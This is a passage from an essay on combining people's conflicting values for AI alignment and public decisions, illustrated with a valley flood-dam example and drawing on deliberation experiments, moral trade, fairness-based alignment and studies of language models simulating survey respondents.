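Mongin also applies his objection to cases with no uncertainty. Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will make life easier for the poor and end the old way of life. One group wants the old ways gone and dislikes helping the poor, while the other has the opposite wishes, but each thinks the bridge brings more good than harm. Mongin says an observer still has no reason to endorse the bridge. This is less convincing because, as in many ordinary compromises, neither group is mistaken about what it will get, and stopping the bridge would leave both worse off by their own standards.

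In 2014 the economists Itzhak Gilboa, Larry Samuelson and David Schmeidler proposed a test that distinguishes the two cases. A project passes if there is a single set of probabilities on which everyone would gain. The bridge with known effects passes, but the dam fails because Ana gains only if development is more likely than not, and Ben only if it is less likely than not.

The analyst can ask residents how much they value each outcome and ask forecasters how likely each outcome is. This is close to what economists call the ex post approach, which, as Mongin points out, doesn't specify where the probabilities should come from. The outcomes may also be gambles. Ana may value "development" at +10 because she expects jobs in the new hotels, so her values include part of her forecast.

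### What people would want if they knew more

Replacing Ana's forecast with a better one is a small step towards idealisation, asking what people would want if they were better informed or more reflective. In a full-information account, what is good for someone is what they would want for themselves if they knew all the relevant facts and reasoned well. The philosopher Peter Railton describes a traveller who feels ill and craves milk, not knowing that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. A fully informed version of him would want his actual self to drink clear fluids.

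Reflective equilibrium, a method the philosopher John Rawls made famous, relies less on new facts. People compare their principles with their judgements about particular cases and revise either until they fit together. Chloe might believe that nobody should ever have to leave home against their will, but also that the police were right to evacuate her street during the last flood. She could give up one of these beliefs, or narrow her principle to rule out only permanent removal.

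In 2004 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed using idealisation to set the goal of a very powerful AI system. In his proposal, called coherent extrapolated volition, the system would predict what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be, and had developed further together. It would act where those predicted wishes agreed. The moral graph relies on a similar idea, but it uses people's actual judgements about which values are wiser instead of predictions.

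Coherent extrapolated volition still needs a rule for combining people's wishes. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* argues for Harsanyi's weighted sum, because otherwise the system might choose an option that everyone considers worse than another. When a commenter pointed out that people's beliefs differ, the author replied that the system could consider what everyone would want if they knew the probabilities as well as it did.

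That would work for the case of Ana and Ben's dam, since the system would give both the same forecast. It works less well if people would still disagree about the chances after seeing the same evidence, because the system would then have to choose starting probabilities for them.

### Path, convergence and consent

The result of idealisation may depend on the order in which people learn things. Chloe might first spend a month with families who lost relatives in floods, then a month with families who never got over being relocated. The opposite order could leave her with different values, and neither order is obviously right.

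An analyst could reply by considering many orders and keeping only the conclusions that most of them share. The analyst can be fairly confident that Chloe rejects doing nothing if she does so whatever the order, but should leave open her choice between the dam and relocation if it depends on the order.

People may also fail to converge. Full information would correct Ana's and Ben's forecasts, but it might not change their weights of 0.6 and 0.4. Yudkowsky proposes acting only where people's idealised wishes agree, and making it easier to block an action than to approve one. This prevents a narrow majority from remaking the world. But doing nothing is one of the valley's four options, and the floods would continue while the system waited for agreement.

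The objection about consent is that a person might reject what their idealised self wants. Suppose a perfect simulation shows that Chloe would choose relocation if she knew everything. She still hasn't chosen it, and going ahead with the relocation would override her just as much as if nobody had run the simulation. Yudkowsky partly addresses this by considering how hard it would be to explain the idealised wish to the actual person, and whether someone should be able to inspect the result and veto it.

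Actual consent can't always be decisive either. In the discussion of Harsanyi's theorem, one commenter suggested that the system should leave nobody worse off than they would be without it. Another replied that this rule would protect a kidnapper who enjoys keeping a slave.

For decisions about a person's own life, idealisation is usually best used as advice. The analyst can tell Chloe which facts seem to change people's minds and let her decide whether they change hers. If they don't, the analyst has learned something about her values or about the simulation.

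### What deliberative polls change

Nobody can give real people full information, but organisers can give them briefing papers, access to experts and time to talk. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) studied two large online deliberative polls on technology policy that Stanford researchers ran with Meta. The 2022 poll had 6,342 participants in 32 countries, plus a control group of 6,101 people who answered the same questions twice without deliberating.

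Deliberation did not reliably bring people's opinions closer together. The spread of opinions fell on 43 of the 71 questions and rose on 28. In the control group it rose on only two. In the 2023 poll on generative AI, which had 1,529 participants, the spread fell on 40 of 44 questions. So the same kind of discussion can lead to more agreement on one set of issues than on another.

The researchers also measured whether people changed places relative to one another. Suppose Ana supports a proposal more than Ben does beforehand but less than he does afterwards. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs who keep their order minus the share who swap:

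τ = share that keep their order − share that swap.

On the typical question in 2022, τ was 0.248 after deliberation and 0.296 in the control group, so about 38 per cent of pairs swapped places after deliberating, compared with 35 per cent of pairs who had only answered again. The effect was small but appeared on 69 of the 71 questions. Most of the reshuffling would have happened without any discussion, which fits the earlier evidence that many survey answers are unstable.

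A third poll, which randomly assigned 617 people at American colleges to 116 small groups, gives some support to the worry about paths. Members moved further towards supporting a proposal when the statements made in their group were more favourable to it. A one-point difference in the statements' average support, on a scale from 0 to 2, went with a 1.6-point shift in members' support, on a scale from 0 to 10. Even members who said nothing about the proposal tended to shift.

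The link was stronger in groups whose members backed up their statements with examples or anecdotes. That could mean people responded to good reasons, though a vivid anecdote can persuade without being one. Goyal and colleagues also caution that the briefing papers may have changed people's minds before they spoke.

### The Habermas Machine

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested a different kind of deliberation, in which participants never talk to each other. Google DeepMind researchers built an AI mediator and named it the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher known for his work on public debate. In experiments with 5,734 people in the UK, groups of about five discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16:

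1. Each person privately writes a short opinion.
2. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and another predicts how each person would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings as in an election and shows the group the leading statements.
3. The participants rank these statements and write criticisms of the winner.
4. The system drafts revised statements, and the participants rank those too.

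To compare the system with people, the researchers formed 75 groups in which one member acted as mediator and could earn a bonus for writing popular statements. Participants preferred the AI's statement to the human mediator's 56 per cent of the time. The mediators were not professionals, so this doesn't show that the system would beat an experienced mediator. In other groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the original 64 to 68 per cent of the time.

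Opinions on the issues also moved closer together. The score for agreement was the larger side's share of the group minus the smaller side's, so a group split three to two scores 20 points. It rose by about eight points on average, roughly as if one person in every fifth group had joined the larger side. It did not rise among people who only read and rated each other's opinions, so exposure to other views doesn't seem to explain the change. People who saw a human mediator's winning statement converged by a similar amount, which suggests that mediation matters more than whether an AI does it.

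The system's statements reflected the minority's views as well as the majority's. The minority made up 29 per cent of the average divided group. According to a computer analysis of the text, its views had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. Participants' own opinions moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

The researchers then ran an online assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. Support for trying to reduce the prison population rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter rose from 39 to 51 per cent. Opinions on Brexit did not change. Discussion may therefore have less effect when people already hold firm positions.

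### What agreement on a statement shows

People can endorse the same statement without sharing a value. The follow-up essay *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) defines common ground as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, whether or not they deeply believe it. It also warns that in very large groups the system might produce bland statements with little content. For example, Ana and Ben could both endorse "the valley deserves a safe and natural future" and be no closer to choosing between the dam and the wetland.

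People may also trust the mediator for the wrong reasons. In a 2025 letter that MINT Lab summarises, the philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg suggest that participants may have thought the system more objective than it was because they misunderstood how it worked. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's argument that the system's aim of optimising for consensus may conflict with Habermas's theory. According to the blog post *Habermas distances himself from Google's "Habermas Machine"* (2025), Habermas said that year that the researchers had misunderstood him.

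Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, argues that the experiments can't show whether participants reasoned their way to common ground or the system just found words they could all accept. A measure called the Deliberative Reason Index could help. Participants rate a list of considerations, such as "floods are getting worse", and rank the policies. For each pair of people, researchers calculate how similar their ratings are and how similar their rankings are, both as correlations. The index is

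1 − 2 × the average gap between the two correlations.

Suppose Ana's and Ben's ratings of the considerations correlate at 0.8, but their rankings of the policies correlate at −0.2. The gap is 1, so the index is −1. They see the issue in much the same way but back different policies, perhaps because they disagree about what the policies would do. If discussion raises the correlation between their rankings to 0.6, the index rises to 0.6. The index would also be high if they disagreed about the considerations as much as they disagreed about the policies. Since the considerations include both facts and values, the analyst still needs the earlier questions to tell disagreement about facts from disagreement about values.

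Flechtner used the index to test whether AI systems could deliberate in people's place. Groups of five language models from late 2025 discussed 12 topics from citizens' assemblies. Their discussions were about as polite and well-reasoned as people's, but even with detailed instructions, their index rose by only 0.029 on average, compared with 0.099 in the human assemblies. The models' opinions also started about a third as far apart as people's. An analyst who simulated the valley's debate with such models would probably miss much of the disagreement.

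AI may be more useful for helping people prepare for a discussion. In an experiment reported in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), some participants reflected on an issue with an AI system before discussing it with each other. The gap between the most extreme opinions in their groups narrowed by 0.56 points during the discussion, compared with 0.45 and 0.37 in the other two conditions. Participants' overall change of opinion was similar in all three conditions, so the AI did not seem to be steering them.

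Ana and Ben may still disagree after a good discussion. Suppose they share their evidence and agree that the chance of a major flood is 30 per cent. Ana's weights put the dam 6 points ahead of the wetland, while Ben's put the wetland 6 points ahead. More flood data won't settle this, because they now disagree only about how much safety matters compared with nature.

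## What to do when values still conflict

Ana and Ben now agree about the floods but still want different things. The council could look for a deal that both accept. It could let people with different values live under different arrangements. Or it could give up on a shared ranking and seek agreement only on fair rules for deciding.

### Trading across moral views

People with different moral views can trade, just as people with different tastes can. Ord's *Moral Trade* defines a moral trade as an exchange that both sides think makes the world better or helps them better meet their moral obligations. The *moral trade* entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site about doing good effectively, gives an example. Greg wants Paul to be a vegetarian, and Paul wants Greg to give more to anti-poverty charities. If Paul gives up meat and Greg donates 1 per cent of his income, both consider the result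 an improvement.

Ana and Ben have nothing to trade if only the dam and the wetland are at stake. Suppose the council could also ban pesticides near the river, and will restore the wetland if Ana and Ben make no deal.

| Change from the wetland with no ban | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Dam instead of wetland | +6 | −6 |
| Pesticide ban | −2 | +10 |
| Both | +4 | +4 |

Both prefer the package to the wetland with no ban. As with Nash's bargaining solution, the analyst needs no common unit to see this, but the result depends on what would happen without an agreement. If the council would build the dam anyway, Ana gains nothing by accepting the ban.

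The deal also requires each side to trust the other to do what it promised, a problem that the blog post *Counterfactual Trust* (2014) raises. For example, a new council could lift the pesticide ban once the dam is built. Ben also needs to know that Ana wasn't going to support the ban anyway, or he would be giving up the wetland for nothing. A trade that pleases both of them can still harm Chloe, who had no part in it.

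### How much each side could get

*Convergence and Compromise* (2025) is an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the long-term effects of advanced AI. It considers whether people with different values could each get most of what they want from the future, and argues that their values probably won't converge. People now agree about health and wealth partly because these are useful for almost any goal. For example, someone who thinks a good life consists of pleasure and someone who thinks it consists of getting what one wants both favour curing diseases. But far more powerful technology would let them pursue their values much further, so their goals could become very different. The first might aim for permanent bliss with hardly any wishes left, which the second might consider almost worthless.

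Trade could still give two groups with conflicting values nearly everything they want. Suppose most people want a future that is wonderful by common-sense standards, while a minority wants as much total happiness as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority all the other galaxies within reach. The majority loses little because one galaxy is enough for what it wants.

The same reasoning applies to 100 hectares of flood plain that Ana and Ben have to divide:

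| Ana wants | Ben wants | A possible deal | Ana gets | Ben gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hectares for a flood bank, and no more | As much marsh as possible | 10 hectares of bank, 90 of marsh | 100% | 90% |
| As much pasture as possible | As much marsh as possible | 50 hectares of each | 50% | 50% |
| As much pasture as possible | As much marsh as possible | 100 hectares of grazed marsh, which serves each aim 70% as well | 70% | 70% |

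Trade is easy in the first row because Ana's wish is limited. In the second, both have "linear" values, meaning each extra hectare matters as much as the last, so any gain for one is an equal loss for the other. The third row keeps the same values but adds what Forethought calls a hybrid good, which serves both aims at once. Forethought's example is a society whose members are both very happy and very wise.

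Similar values can make trade harder. Two people who care most about worship, but worship different gods, may have little to offer each other, though either could make a deal with an environmentalist. The two worshippers might be very close together on a map of broad values such as Schwartz's, so distance in a value space is a poor guide to whether people can reach a deal.

Forethought is only modestly optimistic, because it expects linear values to become more common as people grow richer and satisfy their limited wishes. William MacAskill, who co-wrote the essay, used to think that the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, was less than 1 per cent of what it could be. The essay's arguments raised his estimate to between 5 and 10 per cent. These figures are personal judgements, but they show that someone who takes trade seriously can still expect most of the possible value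 to be lost.

### Threats

Bargaining also gives people a reason to make threats. In Forethought's example, Alice, who doesn't care about animals, threatens to mistreat many of them unless Bob, who does care, gives her resources. Whether or not Bob gives in, he will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without Alice. Ben would be in the same position if the water company threatened to drain an old marsh, at some cost to itself, unless he stopped opposing the dam.

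Even if only a few threats are carried out, they can do great damage by the standards of someone who weighs harms more heavily than benefits. If Ben thinks a ruined hectare of marsh is 20 times as bad as a healthy one is good, ruining 5 hectares out of 100 outweighs the other 95, since 95 − 20 × 5 = −5. Forethought says it has not studied threats in depth, but thinks preventing them could be worth large sacrifices.

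A common value space could make it easier to threaten people, because anyone who can read Ben's record can see what he would give up the most to protect. The analyst should therefore keep individual trade-offs private and publish only summaries.

### Several value systems side by side

If residents can't agree on one value system, they could form groups that each have their own. In the Swiss train study, the algorithm assigned every traveller to a group. Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, propose a method that lets people refuse. Each person starts with a grounding, a set of weights, and a limit on how far they are willing to move on each. The method then works as follows:

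1. Link any two people whose groundings and weights are both close enough to satisfy the stricter person's limits.
2. Move each person a little towards the people they are linked to, and a little back towards their own original values.
3. Cut links between people who are now too far apart, and add links between people who are now close enough.
4. Repeat until everyone in each linked group has the same value system.

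Anyone with no links keeps their own values. The agreed system is the one with the smallest total loss for the group's members. For each weight, a member's loss is

( (agreed weight − own weight) / (1 − own weight) )².

The denominator makes people less willing to move on values they already weight heavily, and it gives people with extreme weights more influence. Suppose Ana gives safety 0.6 and nature 0.4, while her neighbour Dev gives safety 0.1 and nature 0.9. If both have wide enough limits to form a group, their agreed weight on nature is 0.86, far closer to Dev's 0.9 than to the midpoint of 0.65. A resident who understood this could gain influence by exaggerating their weights.

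The limits may also protect people less than they seem to. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues want each agreement to stay within every member's limits, measured from that person's original values. But the rule for keeping links compares people's current values. Suppose five residents give nature weights of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and none is willing to move by more than 0.25. Each is close enough to the next to form a link, so all five can converge on 0.5, which is 0.4 from where the first and last residents began. A final check against everyone's original values would fix this.

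The researchers applied the method to 876 participants in the Dutch energy consultation described earlier. They set the same limits for everyone, based on how far apart pairs of participants were.

| Limit | Groups of Dutch participants | Groups of European countries |
|---|---|---|
| Lower quartile of distances | 45 | 11 |
| Median distance | 8 | 2 |
| Upper quartile of distances | 3 | 1 |
| Largest distance | 1 | not tested |

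With the strictest limits, the Dutch participants formed one large group and many tiny ones, often of a single person. The researchers preferred the eight groups, which ranked the energy policies very differently. One group's top choice was for residents to generate their own energy, which four others ranked last or joint last. In the European data, which covered 36 countries, the median limit placed most Eastern European countries with Italy and Portugal in a group that leaned towards religiosity, and most Western European countries in one that leaned towards permissiveness.

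When people were divided into groups, the values they agreed on were generally closer to their own than under a single consensus. This is partly automatic, since a separate group for each person would fit perfectly. No participant said how far they would concede, so the study shows what would happen at various assumed levels of tolerance, not whom people would refuse to join.

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that a municipality could adopt different policies in different areas, especially where one group has a large majority. The valley could do this for rules about gardens or for grants to flood-proof houses. It could not do this for a dam, because it has only one river and a dam upstream changes the water level for every group.

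Suppose 60 residents form a group that wants the dam, while groups of 25 and 15 want the wetland for different reasons. The dam wins by 60 to 40 if the council counts people, but the wetland wins by two to one if it counts groups. Setting slightly wider limits for each group might merge the two smaller ones, which would make the count of groups a tie. Grouping residents clarifies what they disagree about, but the council still needs a rule for combining their views.

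### Fair terms instead of shared values

Some philosophers think people who disagree about values should look for principles they can all accept as fair. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) argues that theorists should mainly try to find such principles and do not have to identify the true morality. In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel and Keeling develop this into an account of AI alignment as treating people's claims fairly, where a claim is something a person can reasonably ask of others.

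Gabriel and Keeling begin their chapter of *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) with two popular goals for AI systems: following human intentions, and being helpful, honest and harmless. Neither gives enough guidance when people's interests conflict. They give the example of an assistant that gets its user a scarce opportunity at someone else's expense, so that helping one person means harming another.

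Their second objection is that people affected by a system are owed a justification for what it does, and they hold different beliefs about what is valuable. Telling Ben that the dam scores best on Ana's weights gives him no reason to accept it. Gabriel and Keeling therefore want AI systems to follow principles that come from a fair process.

The chapter uses this idea to classify failures. An AI system is misaligned if, for example, it disproportionately favours the developer over the user, the user over society, or society over the user. In the valley, a scheme could unfairly favour the water company over residents, residents over the taxpayers who fund it, or the wider public over Chloe. This definition depends heavily on what counts as disproportionate, which the chapter leaves to be decided under the agreed principles.

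One candidate for a fair process is Rawls's veil of ignorance, in which people choose principles without knowing their own position in society. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, tested this idea in five studies with 2,508 participants. People who didn't know their position were more likely than those who did to choose principles that put the worst-off first, and to endorse that choice on reflection. Concern for fairness explained the difference better than political views or attitudes to risk did.

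The veil alone doesn't settle which principles are fair. *Justice After Identity* (Neuman, 2026) points out that Harsanyi used a similar device to argue for utilitarianism. If Ana had an equal chance of being anyone in the valley and wanted the highest expected utility, she would choose the option with the highest total utility, even if the worst-off resident did badly.

People also disagree about procedures. Ben may want one vote per resident, while Chloe wants extra votes for people whose houses flood. People may still find it easier to agree on a rule for the next 50 decisions than on the dam, since nobody knows which side they will be on each time. But people with more money, expertise or inside information will have more influence over almost any procedure.

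Accountability can help when people can't vote on every decision. According to *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, people often accept controversial decisions by unelected officials if elected bodies oversee the officials and the officials can give reasons that others can challenge. The engineer who decides at night whether to release water from the dam could be held accountable in the same way.

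### The case against expecting convergence

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress*, go further and reject what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the assumption that rational people with enough time and information would eventually agree on a single ethics. They find this assumption in proposals such as coherent extrapolated volition. They borrow the philosopher Richard Rorty's picture of moral progress as sewing together a quilt of many colours.

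Their main evidence is that some disagreements persist even when people have more education, information and time to think. In the deliberative polls described earlier, discussion sometimes widened the spread of opinion. Societies still function because they have courts, traffic laws, property rules and habits of compromise. Someone who loses a court case can obey the ruling without changing their mind about who was right.

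Leibo and colleagues want AI systems to follow the norms of the communities they work in, and they want authority to be spread over many bodies. For example, farmers upstream might share water by taking turns, while the town downstream charges by the litre. Neither group has to adopt the other's idea of fairness, provided they agree on how much water reaches the town.

They also largely reject the distinction between fact and opinion, because standards of evidence vary between cultures. Their argument doesn't need this rejection. The standards of evidence that residents accept don't affect how high the river will rise, so residents have good reason to prefer forecasters who have been right before.

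A more serious difficulty is that peace can be unfair. Leibo and colleagues list coercion, self-interest and habit among the reasons people follow rules they disagree with. A valley in which poorer families always lived on the lowest ground might be stable. Anyone who objects to that arrangement has to appeal to a standard beyond the local norms.

Agreement can hide unfairness too. Neuman examines whether language models could give impartial moral advice, and warns that they may settle on safe abstractions that "avoid deciding whose interests must yield". A single moderate answer, like a country's average, can also hide the fact that groups hold incompatible values.

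The council can guard against this by requiring every proposed compromise to state who would move, who would pay and whose land would flood. Neuman also suggests testing models on invented groups with unfamiliar names. If a model recommends a different scheme when the rich and poor streets swap names but their losses stay the same, it is responding to the names.

### Every shared decision still ranks something

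Defenders of a common ranking can reply that fair terms still involve one. If the council builds the dam, it has put the dam above the wetland, whatever it says about respecting all values. Leibo and colleagues nearly concede this. They observe that even the goal of preventing human extinction, once made concrete, forces choices that reflect particular values, such as which sacrifices are acceptable and which parts of human life must survive.

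The reply is correct about single decisions, but it doesn't show that a society needs a complete ranking or fixed weights. The council has to choose one of the four options, but it can leave the other three unranked and apply a different trade-off next year. A fair procedure also gives Ben a reason to accept the dam even if he doesn't think Ana's weights are better than his.

The trade-offs implied by a series of decisions can also show whether a procedure is fair. Suppose the council repeatedly refuses to spend $50,000 on works that would prevent $200,000 of damage in Chloe's street, but approves similar works elsewhere that would prevent only $60,000. If it knows these figures, it is giving a dollar of Chloe's losses less than a third of the weight it gives a dollar of other people's. Chloe can ask the council to justify these weights, even if it never agreed on any.

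### Minorities, vetoes and rights

Majority voting can fail to account for how much a minority cares. Suppose 90 residents would each gain 1 point from banning boats on the river, while 10 who fish for a living would each lose 20. The ban wins the vote by 90 to 10, although the losses total 200 points and the gains only 90. Forethought lists such bans among the ways majority rule could prevent valuable compromises.

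Adding up points protects these ten, but it can sacrifice someone else. If 1,000 people downstream would each gain 1 point from flooding Chloe's house, and she would lose 500, flooding it would produce the higher total.

Giving everyone a veto would protect Chloe, but it would also block most changes. If each of 200 residents has an independent 1 per cent chance of objecting, the chance that nobody objects is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent. Like coherent extrapolated volition, a veto favours doing nothing. It also makes threats profitable, because a resident who doesn't mind the dam could still demand payment for not blocking it.

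Rights are narrower, and they remove certain options before anyone adds up the gains. For example, a right might rule out any scheme that takes a person's home without consent. Gabriel and Keeling note in their chapter that people often settle conflicts over matters such as privacy by appealing to rights, without weighing the competing interests. A right also differs from a minimum level of welfare. Forcing Chloe to move to a better house might leave her above any minimum and still violate her right to decide where she lives.

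However, Sen showed in 1970 that even very limited rights can conflict with the Pareto principle. Suppose one permit for a wood stove is available. Ana dislikes stoves and would most like nobody to have the permit, but would rather have it herself than let Ben have it. Ben would most like Ana to have it, because he thinks she would learn to enjoy the stove, but would rather have it himself than see it go unused. If Ana has a right to refuse the permit, nobody having it ranks above Ana having it. If Ben has a right to accept it, Ben having it ranks above nobody having it. But both prefer Ana having it to Ben having it, so by the Pareto principle Ana having it ranks above Ben having it, which completes a cycle.

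Most people would respect both rights and let Ben have the stove, unless he and Ana made a deal. That seems reasonable, since each right concerns the holder's own home. The choice is harder when two rights protect equally serious interests. If the only flood bank that could save Ana's street has to run through Chloe's kitchen, the council must decide whether Chloe's right to stay has an exception for danger to others, and what compensation she is owed.

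### Who has a claim

The results of all these methods depend on whose values and interests they include. Gabriel and Keeling allow that "society" could include future generations, animals and the environment, but leave their claims for later work. This gap matters because, as Forethought explains, much moral progress came from mistreated groups protesting and organising. Some of those affected can't do that, including the roughly 200 million chickens that people kill each day. Future digital minds, if anyone builds them, might be designed never to complain.

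Children, future people and animals need different treatment. A ten-year-old in the valley has values the analyst can ask about, but may understand little about what a dam would do in 50 years. People who don't yet exist have no values to measure. Fish have interests in clean water and a clear route upstream, but no view about how to weigh safety against nature.

The simplest approach is to count such interests only as far as today's voters care about them. If residents give fish an average weight of 2 per cent, the interests of the fish count for 2 per cent, however badly the dam would harm them. Moral trade can improve on this when protection is cheap. Suppose the dam's supporters barely care about fish but could cheaply add a fish ladder, a series of pools that lets fish swim past. Ben could accept the dam in exchange for the ladder. But if the ladder cost half as much as the dam, Ben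 might have nothing valuable enough to offer, even though the fish would need it just as much.

The council could instead appoint guardians to speak for those who can't take part, but it would then have to decide how much influence to give them. Suppose 200 adults vote today and another 300 people will live in the valley during the dam's lifetime. If a guardian had one vote for each future resident, they could outvote all 200 adults, but with only a single vote they would almost never change the result.

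A language model could help a guardian find neglected arguments, but Neuman argues that consulting a simulated community can't replace consulting a real one, because people have political standing as well as opinions. The council should therefore ask the valley's children and the towns downstream directly. Nobody can consult people born in 2090 or the fish, so it may be better to protect them with fixed limits, such as a minimum flow of water or a fund that pays to remove the dam when it wears out. The council would still have to choose those limits, and the people and animals they protect couldn't tell it if it chose badly.

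## Testing a representation before relying on it

The analyst now has an entry for each resident, and the council wants to use these entries to decide what to build. But an entry can fit everything Ben has said so far and still be wrong about what he will choose next. The analyst should run five tests, starting with prediction, because comparing which options win under different voting rules is only useful if the entries describe what people want.

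| Test | What to measure | What counts as failure | What to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | How often an entry predicts choices the analyst did not use to build it | It does no better than guessing everyone's most common answer | Ask about the topic directly, or add a missing value |
| Stability | How often people give the same answer weeks later | Their order of the leading options changes | Record a range, and ask for reasons |
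| Subgroups | Prediction error in each group | One group's error is much larger, and its members' own inconsistency doesn't explain why | Collect more answers from that group, and ask what it means by each value |
| Sensitivity | The winner under each defensible form, unit and aggregation rule | The winner changes | Measure whatever the result depends on, or leave the options unranked |
| Endorsement | Whether people recognise and accept their own entry | They can't tell it from a neighbour's, or they object to it | Correct the entry and repeat the prediction test |

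### Predicting new choices

The analyst has to set some answers aside before building the entries. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) describes 6,276 members of a long-running Dutch survey panel using their earlier answers, then checks the descriptions against their later ones. It also uses answers from the panel's regular questionnaires to predict answers to one-off surveys, and vice versa. This is a harder test than hiding a few answers at random, because a randomly hidden question often closely resembles one the analyst has already seen.

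A high score means little without a baseline. If 80 per cent of residents want earlier flood warnings, assuming that every resident wants them will be right 80 per cent of the time, but it uses no information about Ana in particular.

People's own consistency is a second benchmark. If Ana chooses the dam over the wetland 85 per cent of the time, no method can predict her next answer with more than 85 per cent accuracy. Any two of her answers match 74.5 per cent of the time (0.85² + 0.15²), so a good entry can predict her next answer better than a single earlier answer can.

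### Language models as stand-ins for respondents

Interviewing everyone is expensive, so researchers have tried asking language models to answer as particular people. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) used an AI voice interviewer to question 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. The participants also completed surveys and experiments, and repeated them two weeks later. In the updated version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 uses this material to predict unseen answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire.

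| Source of the prediction | Accuracy | Accuracy relative to people's own consistency | Share of the gap between the top and bottom rows closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's most common answer | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Model given demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Model given the interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Model given the interview and surveys | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| The person's own answers two weeks apart | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

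Even the demographic model scores well in the third column, though it barely beats always guessing the most common answer. The last column is more informative, and by that measure the interviews and surveys helped a great deal. They didn't help with games played for real money, where predictions based on them were no closer to people's choices than the average choice was.

Other tests have been less encouraging. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) studied "digital twins", language models that were each given one person's answers to more than 500 questions. Across 19 new studies, the twins were 74.8 per cent accurate, compared with 74.6 per cent for models given only demographic facts and 62.9 per cent for random answers. The average correlation between people's answers and their twins' was only 0.20.

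In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) explain how a twin can seem accurate while containing little information about the person. Suppose the average answer to a question about the dam is 60 out of 100 and Ana answers 80. A model that predicts 60 for everyone will often be fairly close, but it misses the 20 points that distinguish Ana from the average. In four datasets, predicting the average answer beat the language model by 1.1 to 2.9 points on a 100-point accuracy scale.

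In a dataset where people answered the same questions twice, 61 per cent of the variation in these individual differences was stable, so they aren't just noise. Most of the stable part was specific to particular questions rather than the result of some people giving higher answers to everything. The language model recovered about a tenth of this question-specific part, while people's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58 per cent.

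Differences in topic probably explain much of the contrast with Park's results. Park and colleagues removed questions that overlapped with the interview, but the transcripts still contained the answer to about one scored question in ten and gave some basis for inferring about four in ten. Many of Peng's studies had little to do with the information given to the twins. Ahn and colleagues also found that the model recovered about a quarter of the question-specific differences on support for policies, but less than 1 per cent on other topics. Park's newer model may explain some of the contrast too, although Ahn and colleagues found no improvement from several models newer than their main one.

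A model given a long interview with Chloe about floods could therefore help fill in a missing answer about flood policy, but it shouldn't replace asking her about relocation.

Models are more useful for studying groups. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) predicted the direction of differences between groups correctly 84.3 per cent of the time without any individual interviews, compared with 76.8 per cent for a statistical model based on demographics. But a model can get a group's results right without identifying who holds which view. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, point out that shuffling the simulated answers among people would leave the group's results unchanged. They found that digital twins could reproduce average effects while revealing little about which individuals differed from the average.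 Collecting some human answers can correct a twin's average error, but it can't supply the missing information about individuals.

### Asking again

People are least consistent about difficult choices. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger study, which recruited 82 people, participants gave their usual answer at least 99 per cent of the time in easy cases, but only 86 to 88 per cent of the time in controversial ones. An analyst who repeats only easy questions will therefore overestimate how stable people's values are.

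Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with 404 people over three to five sessions. On average, participants changed 6 to 20 per cent of their answers, depending on the case. Models fitted to each person's choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable one. The error rate for the least stable group also tended to rise over time.

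Some participants relied on fewer features of the patients in later sessions, perhaps because they were tired or because they had worked out what mattered to them. Keswani and colleagues note that it's impossible to tell which from the choices alone, so the analyst should ask people why their answers changed. The analyst can discount Ben's second questionnaire if he says he skimmed it, but should give his new answer more weight if he says he has visited a restored marsh.

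### Errors that affect some groups more

Suppose the entries predict 90 per cent of choices by the 160 residents on high ground but only 65 per cent by the 40 on the flood plain. The overall accuracy of 85 per cent hides how much worse the predictions are for the people with the most at stake.

Simulated respondents can also make the members of a group seem too alike. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) found evidence of this in four models, using studies with 3,200 participants across 16 demographic identities. In Park's study, answers simulated from demographic facts had a spread only 70 per cent as large as that of people's real answers. Adding the interviews and surveys raised this to 87 per cent. The demographic simulations also tied people's attitudes too closely to their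 politics, with an average correlation of 0.57, compared with 0.26 in the real answers.

A model's predictions can vary about as much as people's answers do and still assign unusual views to the wrong people. When Peng's team trained a model further on people's earlier answers, the spread of its predictions rose from 63 to 93 per cent of the human spread. But Ahn and colleagues calculate that the model then recovered less than half as much of the question-specific differences between people as it had before the training.

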